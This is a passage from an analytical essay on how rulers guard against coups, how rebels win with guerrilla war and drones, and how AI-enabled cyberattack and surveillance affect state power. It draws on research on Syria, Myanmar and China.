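The total risk is lowest when making the guard slightly stronger raises the risk of a coup by as much as it lowers the risk of a revolution. That happens when 0.4g = 0.3, so g = 0.75 and the total is about 19 per cent. The ruler would choose full strength if coups were impossible, but because of the coup risk chooses a guard too weak to deal with every revolt.

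The ruler gains little here from finding the exact best strength, because any strength from 0.5 to 1 keeps the total risk at 20 per cent or below. Making the guard less dangerous at any given strength helps much more. If the ruler could halve the coup risk to 0.1g², full strength would become the best choice and the total risk would fall to 10 per cent.

### Whether the dilemma is overstated

McMahon and Slantchev object that this kind of reasoning ignores what happens to a general after a successful coup. He inherits the ruler's enemies, so if they are dangerous enough, he may prefer to remain a general.

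In their model, a general of ordinary competence with forces of strength m beats the ruler's personal defences, which have strength 1, with probability m/(m + 1). He beats the outside enemy, which has strength T, with probability m/(m + T). Ruling is worth 1 to him, serving loyally is worth b, and a coup costs him c whether or not it succeeds. Either way, he has to beat the enemy afterwards to enjoy what he has. He therefore stages a coup if

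[m/(m + T)] × [m/(m + 1)] − c > [m/(m + T)] × b

Suppose m is 4, b is 0.5 and c is 0.1. Against a weak enemy (T = 1), a coup is worth 0.54 to the general and loyalty is worth 0.40, so he overthrows the ruler. Against a strong enemy (T = 12), a coup is worth 0.10 and loyalty about 0.13, so he stays loyal. His choice changes at T = 8. A serious threat therefore makes a strong army safer for the ruler to build, which is the opposite of what the dilemma suggests. For the same reason, a ruler may be in more danger from the army after it has won a war than during the war.

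McMahon and Slantchev show that a ruler who knows how large a threat he faces can always keep his general loyal, although sometimes only by giving him too few troops to meet it. They think coups happen because generals usually know more about the threat than rulers do. A ruler who expects a small threat pays for a small army, which stays loyal but may lose if the threat turns out to be large. A ruler who expects a large threat pays for a bigger army, and if the threat turns out to be small, the general can use that army against the ruler.

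The argument works well for a foreign invasion, or for rebels who would execute the generals along with the ruler, but less well for a crowd. McMahon and Slantchev count domestic opponents among the threats, and in their model, a general who fails to defeat them loses everything. But Bangladesh's army chief let the crowd in Dhaka through and kept his post.

An army can betray a ruler by staging a coup or by declining to defend him. *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (Paine 2022) argues that dictators worry mainly that a competent army will decline to defend them, because such an army often survives a change of government intact. In Paine's theory, a competent army stays loyal only when a radical movement threatens everyone at the top. If Paine is right, a ruler has more to fear from protesters who promise to leave the generals alone than from revolutionaries who threaten to kill them.

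### How rulers coup-proof their armies

Coup-proofing refers to the measures rulers take to make coups by their own forces harder. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan 1999) describes how Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria did it. Quinlivan counts fifteen successful coups in Syria between 1949 and 1970. Hafez al-Assad carried out the last of them and was still in power when Quinlivan wrote, despite losing a war with Israel in 1973.

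All three governments built a second army alongside the regular one. It had to be near the capital and strong enough to fight any disloyal units that approached, but it did not have to be able to win a civil war. Saudi Arabia recruits its National Guard from tribes that stood by the kingdom's founder during a revolt in 1929. In the 1970s the government moved much of the regular army to bases near the borders and placed large units of the Guard between those bases and the capital.

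A second army also gives plotters an opponent with good reason to fight rather than wait to see who wins. *Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin, 2018) found in data from many countries that coups are less likely to succeed where rulers balance the army with other forces. But such forces also anger the army. An earlier paper by De Bruin, summarised in Hamilton College's *De Bruin Presents on Coups and Civil War*, found that they often provoke the coups they are meant to prevent.

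These effects could nearly cancel out. Suppose a ruler faces a 4 per cent chance of a coup attempt each year and half of all attempts succeed, so the yearly risk of losing power is 2 per cent. If a rival force raises the chance of an attempt to 6 per cent and cuts the success rate to 30 per cent, the yearly risk falls only to 1.8 per cent.

Some rulers have used foreign guards, who have no relatives in the crowd and would find it hard to rule the country themselves. In August 1792 the Swiss Guards of Louis XVI defended the royal palace in Paris after many of the French National Guards there had joined the attackers, and several hundred of the Swiss died. But foreign troops are expensive, and they may leave when their own government or paymaster decides the ruler is no longer worth supporting.

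Many rulers recruit from their own family, tribe or religious group. Quinlivan tested the limits of this in Syria, using his rule of thumb of 20 security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants. Alawites made up about 12 per cent of the population, or 120 in every 1,000. Men aged 20 to 39 were 11.4 per cent of the population, so if every Alawite man of that age had served, they would have supplied 13.7 personnel per 1,000 inhabitants. Adding men in their forties raises this to 18.4, which is still short of 20. Alawites could fill the posts that matter most in a coup, but Syria needed other people for the rest of its forces. If AI reduced the number of guards a ruler needed, the ruler could choose them more carefully, but might then have to trust the engineers who run the AI as well.

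Iraq ran into this limit in the 1980s. Its Republican Guard was a single large brigade when the war with Iran began, and Saddam Hussein had filled it with party members, many from his home town, Tikrit. After he came to fear defeat in 1987, the Guard grew to 28 brigades. Tikrit could not supply that many men, so the Guard took in good soldiers from other units and drafted college students. After the Gulf War of 1991, Saddam created a Special Republican Guard, partly to protect himself from the ordinary one.

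Syria had the same trouble with its guards in 1984. Assad had put his brother Rifaat in charge of the Defense Companies, which protected the capital against coups. When Assad fell ill, he began to suspect that Rifaat meant to replace him. Rifaat had four brigades, the largest force in Damascus, so Assad brought in the special forces and part of an armoured division to reinforce the Republican Guard. The two sides faced each other for over a month, during which the sheikhs of one Alawite group reportedly told their followers to leave the Defense Companies. Rifaat backed down after meeting his brother in person, and later went into exile. The force meant to protect Assad had become the main threat to him, and he survived because he had other forces to use against it.

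Rulers also set security agencies to watch the army and one another. Iraq's government created several competing agencies after its only security chief nearly overthrew it in 1973. Shared guilt also helps keep the members of such agencies loyal. When Kurdish rebels captured an Iraqi prison defended by 300 secret policemen and guards, none of the defenders survived. A man who expects to be killed even if he changes sides has no reason to do so early.

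More surprisingly, Quinlivan found that all three governments gave their officers good technical military training. A skilled officer knows how much force it would take to defeat the ruler's second army, so he tries to recruit more units to a plot, but each additional conspirator might reveal it. If each has a 5 per cent chance of doing so, the chance of exposure is about 40 per cent with 10 conspirators and about 87 per cent with 40.

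Some rulers need fewer of these safeguards because they trust their commanders. Meng and Paine argue in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability* that governments founded by rebels tend to last because rebel leaders had to share control with their commanders during the war. After years of fighting together, each side believes the other's promises. A ruler who came to power in another way cannot easily build the same trust.

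Coup-proofing may not make rulers much safer in the long run. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, a study of the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, found that coups became rarer and rulers stayed longer, yet the risk that a ruler would eventually fall to one remained high. Both can be true because small yearly risks add up over a long rule. A yearly risk of 4 per cent amounts to about 25 per cent over seven years, and a yearly risk of 1 per cent to about 26 per cent over thirty. The lower yearly risk is still much better for a ruler, who can expect to stay in power longer.

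### The price in military competence

Coup-proofing can weaken an army even when its individual units are good. Quinlivan found that the special units in the three countries were often better than regular ones because they had newer weapons, higher pay and longer training. But rulers kept these units back to guard the capital, and the units did not work well with the rest of the army. Iraq's chief of staff later said that the Republican Guard had invaded Kuwait in 1990 without his knowledge.

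Shortly before the war of October 1973, the Soviet Union supplied both Egypt and Syria with several hundred modern T-62 tanks. Egypt gave them to the units that led its attack across the Suez Canal. Syria gave them to the Republican Guard and two armoured divisions in reserve, leaving none for the three divisions that opened its attack. Nearly all the Syrian T-62s eventually fought, but only after Syria had lost the advantage of surprise. The Republican Guard lost many of its T-62s on the third day, when two battalions attacked in a battle between whole divisions. The two countries fought on different ground and both attacks ultimately failed, so the tanks' placement explains only part of what happened.

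Promoting officers for loyalty may do more harm than where a ruler stations his units. Many political scientists think dictators knowingly choose worse officers because they are safer. McMahon and Slantchev dispute this. They argue that skill and resources both help a general win, but the ruler has to pay only for the resources, so a ruler who fears a talented general should keep him and give him fewer tanks. In their model, the ruler picks the ablest general he can find from the groups that benefit most from his rule.

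This conclusion depends on treating skill and resources as interchangeable, so that a general who is twice as able is exactly as dangerous with half the forces. But an officer whom the whole army admires may be able to start a coup with almost no troops of his own, as Jerry Rawlings did in Ghana. Taking away such an officer's tanks would not make him much less dangerous, so a ruler might reasonably prefer someone less talented.

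The earlier example shows roughly how much competence a ruler can give up before coup-proofing stops reducing the total risk. Coup-proofing halved the coup risk and lowered the total from about 19 per cent to 10, but this assumed that the guard remained as effective against revolts as before. The gain shrinks as the guard becomes less effective, and disappears when it has lost about 29 per cent of its effectiveness. At a loss of 40 per cent, the total risk is about 22 per cent even if the ruler chooses the best possible strength, which is higher than without coup-proofing.

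Good troops are also of little use against rebels if the ruler is afraid to send them. In *Leader Survival Strategies and the Onset of Civil Conflict*, Powell (2017) points out that rulers who let the regular army decay often still have well-armed and well-trained special units, so weakness alone cannot explain why their countries suffer rebellions. He argues that coup-proofing is more likely to contribute to rebellion when the risk of a coup is high, because the ruler then hesitates to use those units. Rebels in a distant province may then face only the army's worst troops.

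## Rebels who win without the army: guerrilla war, drones and cyberattack

Some rebels take power without first winning over any part of the army. Inkstick Media's *Civil Workshopping* suggests this is normal. It reports that 75 per cent of the states that fall to armed rebellion fall to forces from outside the military. Coups supposedly account for just over 13 per cent, and armies that break apart for 11.2 per cent.

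These percentages cannot be shares of governments that fell. Powell and Thyne counted 235 successful coups between 1950 and 2017. If those were 13 per cent of all armed takeovers, there would have been about 1,800 takeovers, or roughly one per country every seven years. Outside rebels would have carried out more than 1,300 of them.

Inkstick took the numbers from McLauchlin's *State breakdown and Army-Splinter Rebellions* (2023), a study of how armed conflicts begin, so the 75 per cent is almost certainly the share of rebellions that people outside the army started, whether or not they won. Most rebels lose, and estimates of the share of civil wars they have won since 1945 range from about one in ten to one in three, partly because researchers define victory differently. Those victories are too many to dismiss, but the estimates don't show whether the defeated governments' armies were still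 fighting at the end.

McLauchlin focuses mainly on rebellions that begin when an army falls apart. These rebellions are more likely under personal dictators, who tend to have guarded themselves well against coups, and after a superpower withdraws its support. Both conditions matter much less for rebellions that start outside the army.

### How guerrillas avoid an army's strengths

Guerrillas attack small detachments and leave before help arrives. If 10,000 soldiers have to protect 100 towns and bridges, with 100 men at each, 500 rebels can outnumber any one garrison by five to one, even though the army is twenty times as large. Cavaignac could gather his troops in June 1848 because the rebels held only part of one city. An army fighting guerrillas across a whole country would have to abandon most of it to gather its troops the same way.

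Raids of this kind can keep a rebellion alive for decades without bringing it closer to the capital. Mao Zedong, whose communists won China's civil war in 1949, taught that guerrillas must eventually form regular units and beat the army in open battle. Until then they need somewhere to rest and train, usually mountains or forest that the army seldom enters, or land across a border. Holding territory also brings taxes and recruits, but rebels who defend it give the army a fixed target. The Tamil Tigers ran much of northern Sri Lanka as a state, and the army destroyed them there in 2009.

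Foreign supply matters because rebels usually fire ammunition faster than they can capture or make it. They can manage with fewer supplies against a weak state, because its soldiers may sell their weapons or go home when they aren't paid. The government's real advantage in weapons may then be much smaller than its inventory suggests. Coup-proofing can also weaken a state, and *Trading coups for civil war* (Powell, 2014) finds that it generally raises the risk of civil war.

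### Cuba, Afghanistan and Syria

Rebels overthrew all three of these governments against larger and better-armed forces. The figures for Cuba and Afghanistan are common estimates.

| | Cuba, 1959 | Afghanistan, 2021 | Syria, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government forces on paper | About 40,000 | About 300,000 | About 130,000 (in 2020) |
| What foreign backers did | The United States stopped arms shipments in 1958 | American troops and contractors left in 2021 | Iran and Hezbollah pulled out most of their men in 2024 |
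| How the war ended | The ruler fled about five months after his last offensive failed | Kabul fell nine days after the first provincial capital | Damascus fell eleven days after the rebels attacked |

Fidel Castro landed in Cuba in December 1956 with 82 men, but only about twenty of them reached the mountains. In the summer of 1958 the dictator, Fulgencio Batista, sent some 10,000 soldiers against a few hundred guerrillas. The offensive failed, and at least one commander who surrendered later joined the rebels. By late December a general was secretly negotiating with Castro. When Batista fled on New Year's Day, his army still outnumbered the rebels many times over, so Russell could count Cuba among her cases of disloyalty.

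The Taliban survived nearly twenty years of war against American forces in Afghanistan, partly because they had refuges in Pakistan. The Afghan army had aircraft and artillery that the Taliban lacked, but it relied on foreign contractors to keep the aircraft flying, and the contractors left with the American troops. Many of the government's 300,000 soldiers and police existed only on the payroll. In the summer of 2021 garrison after garrison surrendered, often under deals that local elders arranged. The National's *How did the Syrian army collapse so rapidly* (2024) stresses the role of leadership in such collapses, because soldiers need to trust officers whose orders may get them killed.

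Syria's war had been frozen for about four years when Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), an Islamist group that held the north-west, attacked on 27 November 2024. Aleppo, the country's second city, fell in two days. Unlike Castro or the Taliban, HTS had a new weapon, a locally made drone called the Shaheen, and accounts differ on how much it mattered. Arab Center Washington DC's *Deciphering the Quick Collapse of the Assad Regime* lists the quality of the rebels' weapons as one of four decisive factors. Mugtama's *4 Key Factors That Led to the Collapse of the Syrian Army* says the drones disrupted supply lines, hit armoured vehicles and lowered morale. OzArab Media's *Why the Syrian army collapsed so quickly in northern Syria* says only that they may have helped decide the battle.

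The soldiers' own accounts are mostly about low pay and missing men. Reuters' *How Assad's army collapsed in Syria* describes Farhan al-Khouli, a conscript on $40 a month whose outpost had three men instead of nine. When an officer phoned to warn him that a rebel convoy was coming, he changed into civilian clothes, dropped his rifle and walked away, and others followed. Reuters could not verify his story, but its other sources described similar problems. Officers took bribes to let men stay at home, and an Iraqi militia commander knew of a platoon of 30 with only eight soldiers present. Iranian advisers and Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia, had run much of the command structure, and most of them had left by the time the rebel group HTS attacked.

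Drones cannot explain why Syrian soldiers also abandoned posts where they faced only unarmed protesters. Russian aircraft bombed the rebels as they advanced on Hama and Homs, so the government did not simply lack firepower, but it had no effective ground troops there to take advantage of the strikes.

The best units could have defended Damascus for at least a while but did not. Sayigh (2024), in *Anatomy of a Military Fall*, thinks President Bashar al-Assad had broken an unspoken bargain with the Alawites, who lost tens of thousands of men defending him and then saw inflation destroy the value of their pay. Sayigh suggests that the generals may have reached their tipping point when they sensed that Assad could no longer obtain foreign help. The rebels also made surrender easier by generally treating prisoners humanely, which The New Arab considers a key factor in the mass defections. In the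 earlier example of a soldier facing armed rebels, he leaves when the chance of defeat reaches 67 per cent, rather than 83 per cent, if he no longer fears what happens to deserters.

Drones probably helped HTS break through near Aleppo, and its fast advance gave the army little time to recover. But the collapse happened mainly because the army would not fight.

All three cases involved large-scale defection, though more by soldiers going home than by units changing sides. They still count against the idea that rebels must wait for an army to split, because years of guerrilla war had helped wear down each army, much as persistent crowds wore down the troops in Petrograd. Rwanda in 1994 is a clearer counterexample. The government's army fought for about three months, then retreated into Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) with much of its force intact, and the rebels took the country.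 But many of those rebels were experienced soldiers who had served in Uganda's army.

### Cheap drones in Myanmar

Myanmar is a better test of what drones can do for rebels, because its army has lost many men to desertion but has kept fighting. The army seized power in February 2021 and killed hundreds of protesters. Opponents then formed new armed groups, which joined ethnic armies that had fought the state for decades. Arnold (2026), in *How Myanmar's War Became the World's Second Biggest Drone Fight*, puts the army's strength at 350,000. That is only six or seven soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants, far below the usual rule of thumb for putting down a national revolt. But the army had jets and artillery, while the new groups were short even of cartridges.

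The rebels bought drones made for photography and crop spraying and converted them to carry explosives. *The war from the sky* (2025), a report by the conflict monitor ACLED, dates the first reported rebel drone strike to December 2021. By mid-2025 ACLED had counted more than 2,100 such strikes, not including those during battles.

Until late 2023 the rebels mostly gained countryside. Then three of the ethnic armies launched a joint offensive, Operation 1027, in which they probably dropped more than 20,000 bombs from drones. In the first eight months of 2024 rebels across the country took nearly a hundred towns. By the end of that year they held over 40 per cent of the territory, and the army had stable control of only 21 per cent.

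Drones gave the rebels something like an air force, but the timing suggests drones were not enough by themselves. The newer groups had used them for two years without taking many fortified towns. These towns fell once experienced armies with money and a common plan joined the fighting, and the rebels then used captured artillery to take more. The government's troops were also exhausted.

The army responded by copying the rebels. In mid-2024 it bought 2,000 to 3,000 agricultural drones from China and set up a drone directorate. It also installed better jammers at almost all its major bases to cut the radio link between drones and their operators. China feared for its investments if the generals fell, so it restricted exports of drones and parts to the rebels. The price of an agricultural drone rose from about $3,000 in 2023 to $6,250.

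Jamming can hurt rebels more than higher drone prices do, because these drones normally return and fly again. Suppose a $3,000 drone once lasted 30 flights, at $100 a flight. If a drone now costs $6,250 and lasts five flights, each flight costs $1,250. The flight counts are invented, but in this example the higher price roughly doubles the cost per flight, while the shorter life multiplies it by six. One small group in the Sagaing region lost seven drones to jammers and went back to fighting on the ground.

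From June to August 2025, Myanmar's army retook several strategic towns and reopened important highways. It is hard to say how much drones contributed. Conscription had supplied some 70,000 new soldiers for the army's offensives, and ACLED recorded 1,134 conventional airstrikes in the first five months of 2025, up from 197 in the same months of 2023. The BBC's *Myanmar's army is taking back territory with relentless air strikes* attributes the fall of towns along one main highway primarily to Chinese backing. The Star's *Human-wave attacks and drones* (2025) reports that the army recovered Lashio, where the rebels had captured a regional command, through a ceasefire that Chinese officials helped broker.

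The army has had much less success in the countryside. Arnold found that drones lost much of their value there, because the rebels scattered and returned to ambushes. By May 2025, ACLED had recorded at least 191 people killed by the army's own drone strikes, at least 158 of them civilians.

The rebels have since acquired defences as well. In September 2026 the Arakan Army, one of the three groups behind Operation 1027, used electronic warfare to bring down drones carrying food and ammunition to a besieged base, according to Burma News International's *Arakan Army Uses Electronic Warfare to Neutralize Junta Drones in Magway Region*. The same month, rebels sent six drones against an air base near Mandalay. State media said the army had intercepted all six, but the civilian airport that shares the runway was still closed two days later, AGC Communication News' *MYANMAR. La Giunta perde la superiorità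 aerea* reports. The rebels still held more than a third of the country, according to YAC News' *Five years after the coup, Myanmar's resistance holds more than a third* (2026), and the general who led the coup was calling himself president.

Noah Smith, who warned in 2013 that robot armies might end the age of the gun, now argues that every military not built around drones is obsolete. He cites a 2025 NATO exercise in Estonia in which about ten Ukrainians with drones notionally destroyed 17 armoured vehicles in half a day. The economist Brad DeLong, who republished Smith's essay as *All Non-Drone Militaries Are Obsolete*, broadly agrees, but replies that victory still requires occupying ground and keeping it supplied, and that nobody knows what war will look like when both sides fight this way. Both sides now fight this way in Myanmar, where the result so far is closer to stalemate than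 to victory for either.

AI could restore some of the advantage that rebels lost to jamming. A drone that steers itself has no radio link to cut, and Smith thinks this has largely solved the jamming problem in Ukraine. But armies can buy the same software, and cheap weapons help only the rebels who can get them. Nearly all the batteries and motors come from China, and in Myanmar, rebels' access to weapons depended heavily on one foreign government.

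### AI and cyberattack

Software is harder to stop at a border. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, announced that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated network without human help. The network was modelled on that of a company doing sensitive research, and its builders had not deliberately left a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026).

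The test was easier than a real attack because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. He added that the simulated network may still have been more secure than many real ones.

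Some writers on AI governance argue that such skills shrink the group needed to disrupt a state. An attack that once took a team of specialists might take a few people and a small budget, and a smaller group is easier to keep secret. In the earlier example of conspirators who might each expose a plot, cutting their number from ten to three lowers the risk of exposure from about 40 per cent to 14. OpenAI's safeguards and monitoring make it harder to use its models this way. But according to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*, comparable skills may appear in 2027 in open-weight models, which people can download and run without the developer's supervision.

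The main objection is that disrupting a state does not give rebels control of it. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine, and engineers restored it by hand within hours. In January 2022 the Cyber-Partisans, a group opposed to Belarus's ruler, Alexander Lukashenko, encrypted part of the state railway's computer system. They demanded the release of 50 political prisoners and the departure of Russian troops. They got neither, and the troops invaded Ukraine from Belarus the next month. Unless hackers can seize a state's own armed machines, they still need people to occupy the ministries and hold them against soldiers.

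A few hours of disruption might matter more in a coup than in a guerrilla war, because officers are trying to guess which side will win. Erdoğan survived in 2016 partly because he could still reach the public by phone. A government that could not communicate for a morning might look beaten, and undecided units could then bring it down by joining the coup. Cyberattack may therefore help a small group inside the state that already has some soldiers more than it helps guerrillas who have to hold out for years.

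Governments also obtain these tools, often before their opponents do. Myanmar's rebels had cheap drones for about two and a half years before the army bought them in large numbers, but Britain was testing the Astra models before any comparable open-weight model existed. It used the result to tell organisations to repair weaknesses within hours. A government can also use the same cyber skills against rebels who recruit, raise money and buy parts online. But it has far more networks to protect than they do, and many states would struggle to follow Britain's advice. Myanmar's generals relied on China and Russia for their best jammers, and a poor government might need a foreign patron for its cyber defences too.

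## AI surveillance: watching more people with fewer agents

The software that helps a government catch rebels buying drone parts online can also find people who have not yet rebelled. Most of the rulers described so far faced a crowd or a guerrilla army that already existed, and had to hope their soldiers would fight it. If police can arrest a few organisers early enough, they may never have to face a crowd.

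### How surveillance stops revolts before they start

A protest usually needs some people to choose a date and spread the word, and surveillance helps the police find them. Chinese police track dissidents' phones to keep the dissidents away from government offices, according to *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* (Weber 2025). Officials can also stop a group from meeting. When people in Henan province wanted to travel to a protest about their frozen bank deposits in 2022, local officials reportedly barred them from travelling by turning their Covid health codes red (Anastasopoulos and Lian 2026, *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*).

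Surveillance also deters people who would only have attended a protest. If the police can arrest only 500 people in a day, each member of a crowd of 100,000 runs a risk of one in 200. But if cameras have recorded their faces, the police can spend the next six months identifying and arresting them, and a large crowd gives much less protection. Global Voices' *How authoritarian states are building an international market for digital surveillance* (2026) describes a pensioner in the Russian city of Astrakhan who wrote "No to War" on buildings in red marker. The authorities identified him from surveillance footage, and he was sentenced to three years of restricted freedom.

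In the earlier example of a city close to revolt, people who joined faced an expected punishment of 50 if the government survived, and the revolt spread once people expected about 45 per cent of the city to take part. Suppose that the 50 came from a punishment of 125 and a 40 per cent chance of getting caught. If the ruler hires no more soldiers but uses cameras to raise that chance to 80 per cent, the expected punishment doubles to 100 and the tipping point rises to about 77 per cent, which makes the ruler much safer.

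A government that relies on this kind of deterrence may rarely have to shoot anyone. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (2024), the economist Martin Beraja says autocracies "may end up looking less violent" for this reason.

### From the Stasi to 700 million cameras

Secret police could always do these things, but they needed a great many people. By 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's security service, had almost 100,000 regular employees in a country of about 16 million. That is about 6 per 1,000 inhabitants, compared with the one to four officers per 1,000 that ordinary policing takes. *The Digital Dictators* (Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright, CNAS, 2020) reports that, by some accounts, the Stasi also had between 500,000 and two million informers. Estimates from the Stasi's own files are lower, at just under 200,000.

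To have as many secret police per citizen as East Germany had under the Stasi, China would need nearly 9 million full-time officers. Much of the Stasi's work was listening to telephone calls and opening letters, and software can now do the equivalent. According to Weber, China has 700 million surveillance cameras, or one for every two citizens. With the latest AI models, police can search hundreds of thousands of cameras for, say, a person in a green hoodie. Two regional systems that pool data across provincial borders cover areas with about 283 million people.

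These systems don't work equally well everywhere. ChinaFile, which analysed some 76,000 government procurement notices for *State of Surveillance* (2020), judged that coordination between the systems was partial at best. Five years later, Weber still found police software that did not work with other city services, and information from Tibet still reached Beijing through layers of officials.

Language models have since taken over some of the work of compiling files. HRIC (2026), a Chinese human rights group, summarises a report by the AI company Anthropic on a suspected Chinese intelligence operation that used its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. The operators had Claude write dossiers on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan organisations and followers of the banned Falun Gong movement. A Stasi officer might have spent weeks on such a file. Other users linked to Chinese security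 agencies targeted people who organise commemorations of the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests.

Hong Kong is adding such software to an ordinary police force. On 16 November 2026 it switched on facial recognition across a network of about 5,000 police cameras, and it plans to have 60,000 by 2028, The Straits Times reports in *Hong Kong rolls out AI facial recognition across CCTV network*. The police say the cameras had already helped them make more than 2,800 arrests since 2024, without facial recognition. They told Zhao (2026), in *Hong Kong’s AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security*, that the software frees officers for other work and that people will still review whatever it flags. That review may be ineffective. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six AI systems in countries from the United States to China and found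 that users can nullify human oversight by failing to follow the rules.

The Chinese Communist Party added surveillance software to a human network it already had, so China has not yet shown how few people a surveillance state needs. Weber quotes the political scientist Minxin Pei, who argues that millions of informers and spies have done more than cameras or AI to suppress dissent. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, likewise stress the neighbourhood committees, party officials and local police stations the party relies on. They expect AI to make more difference in countries that never built such a network, since governments there can now buy parts of China's system ready-made.

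### Whether facial recognition reduced unrest in China

It is hard to measure whether surveillance works, because governments buy more of it where they expect trouble. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tried to address this problem using data on China's prefectures, usually a city and the land around it. They took 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database of events extracted by computer from news reports. They also searched about three million government contracts and found 28,023 in which police and other security agencies bought from makers of facial-recognition AI.

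They first asked whether unrest led local governments to buy the technology, by comparing each prefecture with itself over time. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (18 more incidents in a quarter), purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations (roughly 0.7 more contracts, compared with an average of 1.7).

Something else, such as a growing economy, might have raised both unrest and purchases, so Beraja and colleagues looked at unrest that they could predict from the weather. On days when there was unrest elsewhere in China, conditions such as thunder and rain helped determine whether a given prefecture had some too. Purchases also rose after unrest predicted from the weather, by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

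The study also found that when the weather favoured unrest, prefectures that had already bought more facial recognition had less of it. One standard deviation more AI cut the effect of the weather by a quarter, and one standard deviation more of both AI and high-resolution cameras cut it by at least half. Weather that would otherwise have brought eight more incidents would bring about six with the extra AI, and four or fewer with the extra AI and cameras. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did AI that hospitals, schools and banks had bought.

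The estimate for AI alone is imprecise, and in the basic comparison the data fit anything from almost no effect to a cut of about half. Prefectures also chose how much AI to buy, so those that bought more may have differed in other ways. The hospitals' and schools' purchases had no effect, which is some evidence against this because it suggests that a modern, well-run local government was not enough to reduce unrest.

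The study also shows that police forces hired significantly fewer people a year after buying the technology, and that more of those they did hire worked at desks rather than on patrol.

The weakest part of the study may be its count of unrest. Göbel and Steinhardt's *Protest Event Analysis Meets Autocracy* compared sources on more than 3,100 protests in three large Chinese cities and found that social media captured 115 times as many as English-language international news. A database built from news reports probably misses most small protests. The percentages could still be right if it misses the same share everywhere. But if officials who buy a lot of AI are also good at keeping protests out of the news, their censorship would look like calm in the study's data. This problem is less likely because Beraja and colleagues found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which differ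 in how sensitive they are to censors.

Carrozza and colleagues point out that the China Dissent Monitor has recorded a continuing rise in public dissent in China while surveillance has grown. The rise counts against the idea that cameras have made the population quiet. It does not refute *AI-tocracy*, because facial recognition could have prevented many protests while unpaid wages and land seizures caused even more. Beraja and colleagues do not think that China's political stability rests mainly on AI, and their data end two years before the large protests of November 2022.

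### Why dictatorships last longer

In their full article on dictatorships worldwide, Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright report that the typical dictatorship lasted about ten years between 1946 and 2000, but has lasted nearly 25 years since then. They split the period at 2000 to mark when digital tools began to spread.

The increase is large, but it could have happened without any new technology. Many weak dictatorships fell around the end of the Cold War and became democracies, so they no longer bring the average down. In a world with ten dictatorships, five lasting 5 years and five lasting 25, the average is 15 years. If the five weak ones become democracies for good, the average rises to 25, although none of the remaining rulers is any safer than before.

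Facial recognition also came late in this period. A dictatorship that was 25 years old in 2020 had spent most of those years without it, and China's Communist Party had already ruled for half a century by 2000. The figures are compatible with digital tools helping dictators survive, but *AI-tocracy* is much better evidence because it compares places that had more of the technology with places that had less.

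### False alarms and missed organisers

Surveillance software often scores people on how likely they are to cause trouble, and someone decides how high a score should trigger an alarm. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that any threshold will hurt the ruler in some way. A low one leads the police to harass innocent people, who may then turn against the government, and a high one leads them to miss real opponents.

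The problem is worse when opponents are rare. Suppose that 1,000 people in a country of 10 million would organise a revolt if they could. The software flags 90 per cent of them, but also 1 per cent of everyone else:

0.90 × 1,000 = 900 organisers

0.01 × 9,999,000 = 99,990 innocent people

Only about one in 112 of the people the software flags is an organiser. The police could raise the threshold until it flagged one innocent person in 10,000, or about 1,000 people, but it might then catch only 300 of the 1,000 organisers.

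Even the low threshold may be worthwhile for the ruler, because the software has reduced the number of people who need a closer look from 10 million to about 100,000. A team of 100 analysts, each checking 20 files a day, would finish in about 50 working days, and a language model could do much of the checking. A secret police force with as many full-time staff per resident as the Stasi would have more than 60,000 in the same country. The police can also watch most of the flagged people more closely instead of arresting them.

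Better software can reduce both kinds of error at once. If it still caught 90 per cent of organisers but wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 100,000, it would produce 900 correct alarms and about 100 false ones. Anastasopoulos and Lian therefore overstate their case when they claim that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. Their argument that people adapt is stronger. Once people know what the software detects, they leave their phones at home or invent new slang, and a system that used to work well starts to miss them.

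Some crowds also have no organisers to find. In 2024 tens of thousands of students in Henan cycled 65 kilometres at night from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng, a craze that began with a trip for dumplings. They waved national flags, and no individual rider would have looked dangerous. Weber writes that the authorities had watched the rides for weeks with drones and cameras, but the size of the crowd shocked them.

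Anastasopoulos and Lian think false alarms have already hurt China's government. Its health-code system quarantined people by mistake, and the two researchers argue that such grievances fed the protests of November 2022, when crowds in several cities held up blank sheets of paper. The government relaxed its Covid rules within weeks. But the protesters were angry about the lockdowns as a whole, and the rules were also damaging the economy, so it is hard to tell how much the software's mistakes contributed.

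After those protests, the authorities detained or pressured some of the participants. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at this kind of work, where the police already have a suspect or a picture. The threshold problem therefore limits a government's ability to predict who will protest much more than its ability to identify protesters afterwards, and fear of being identified keeps many people at home.

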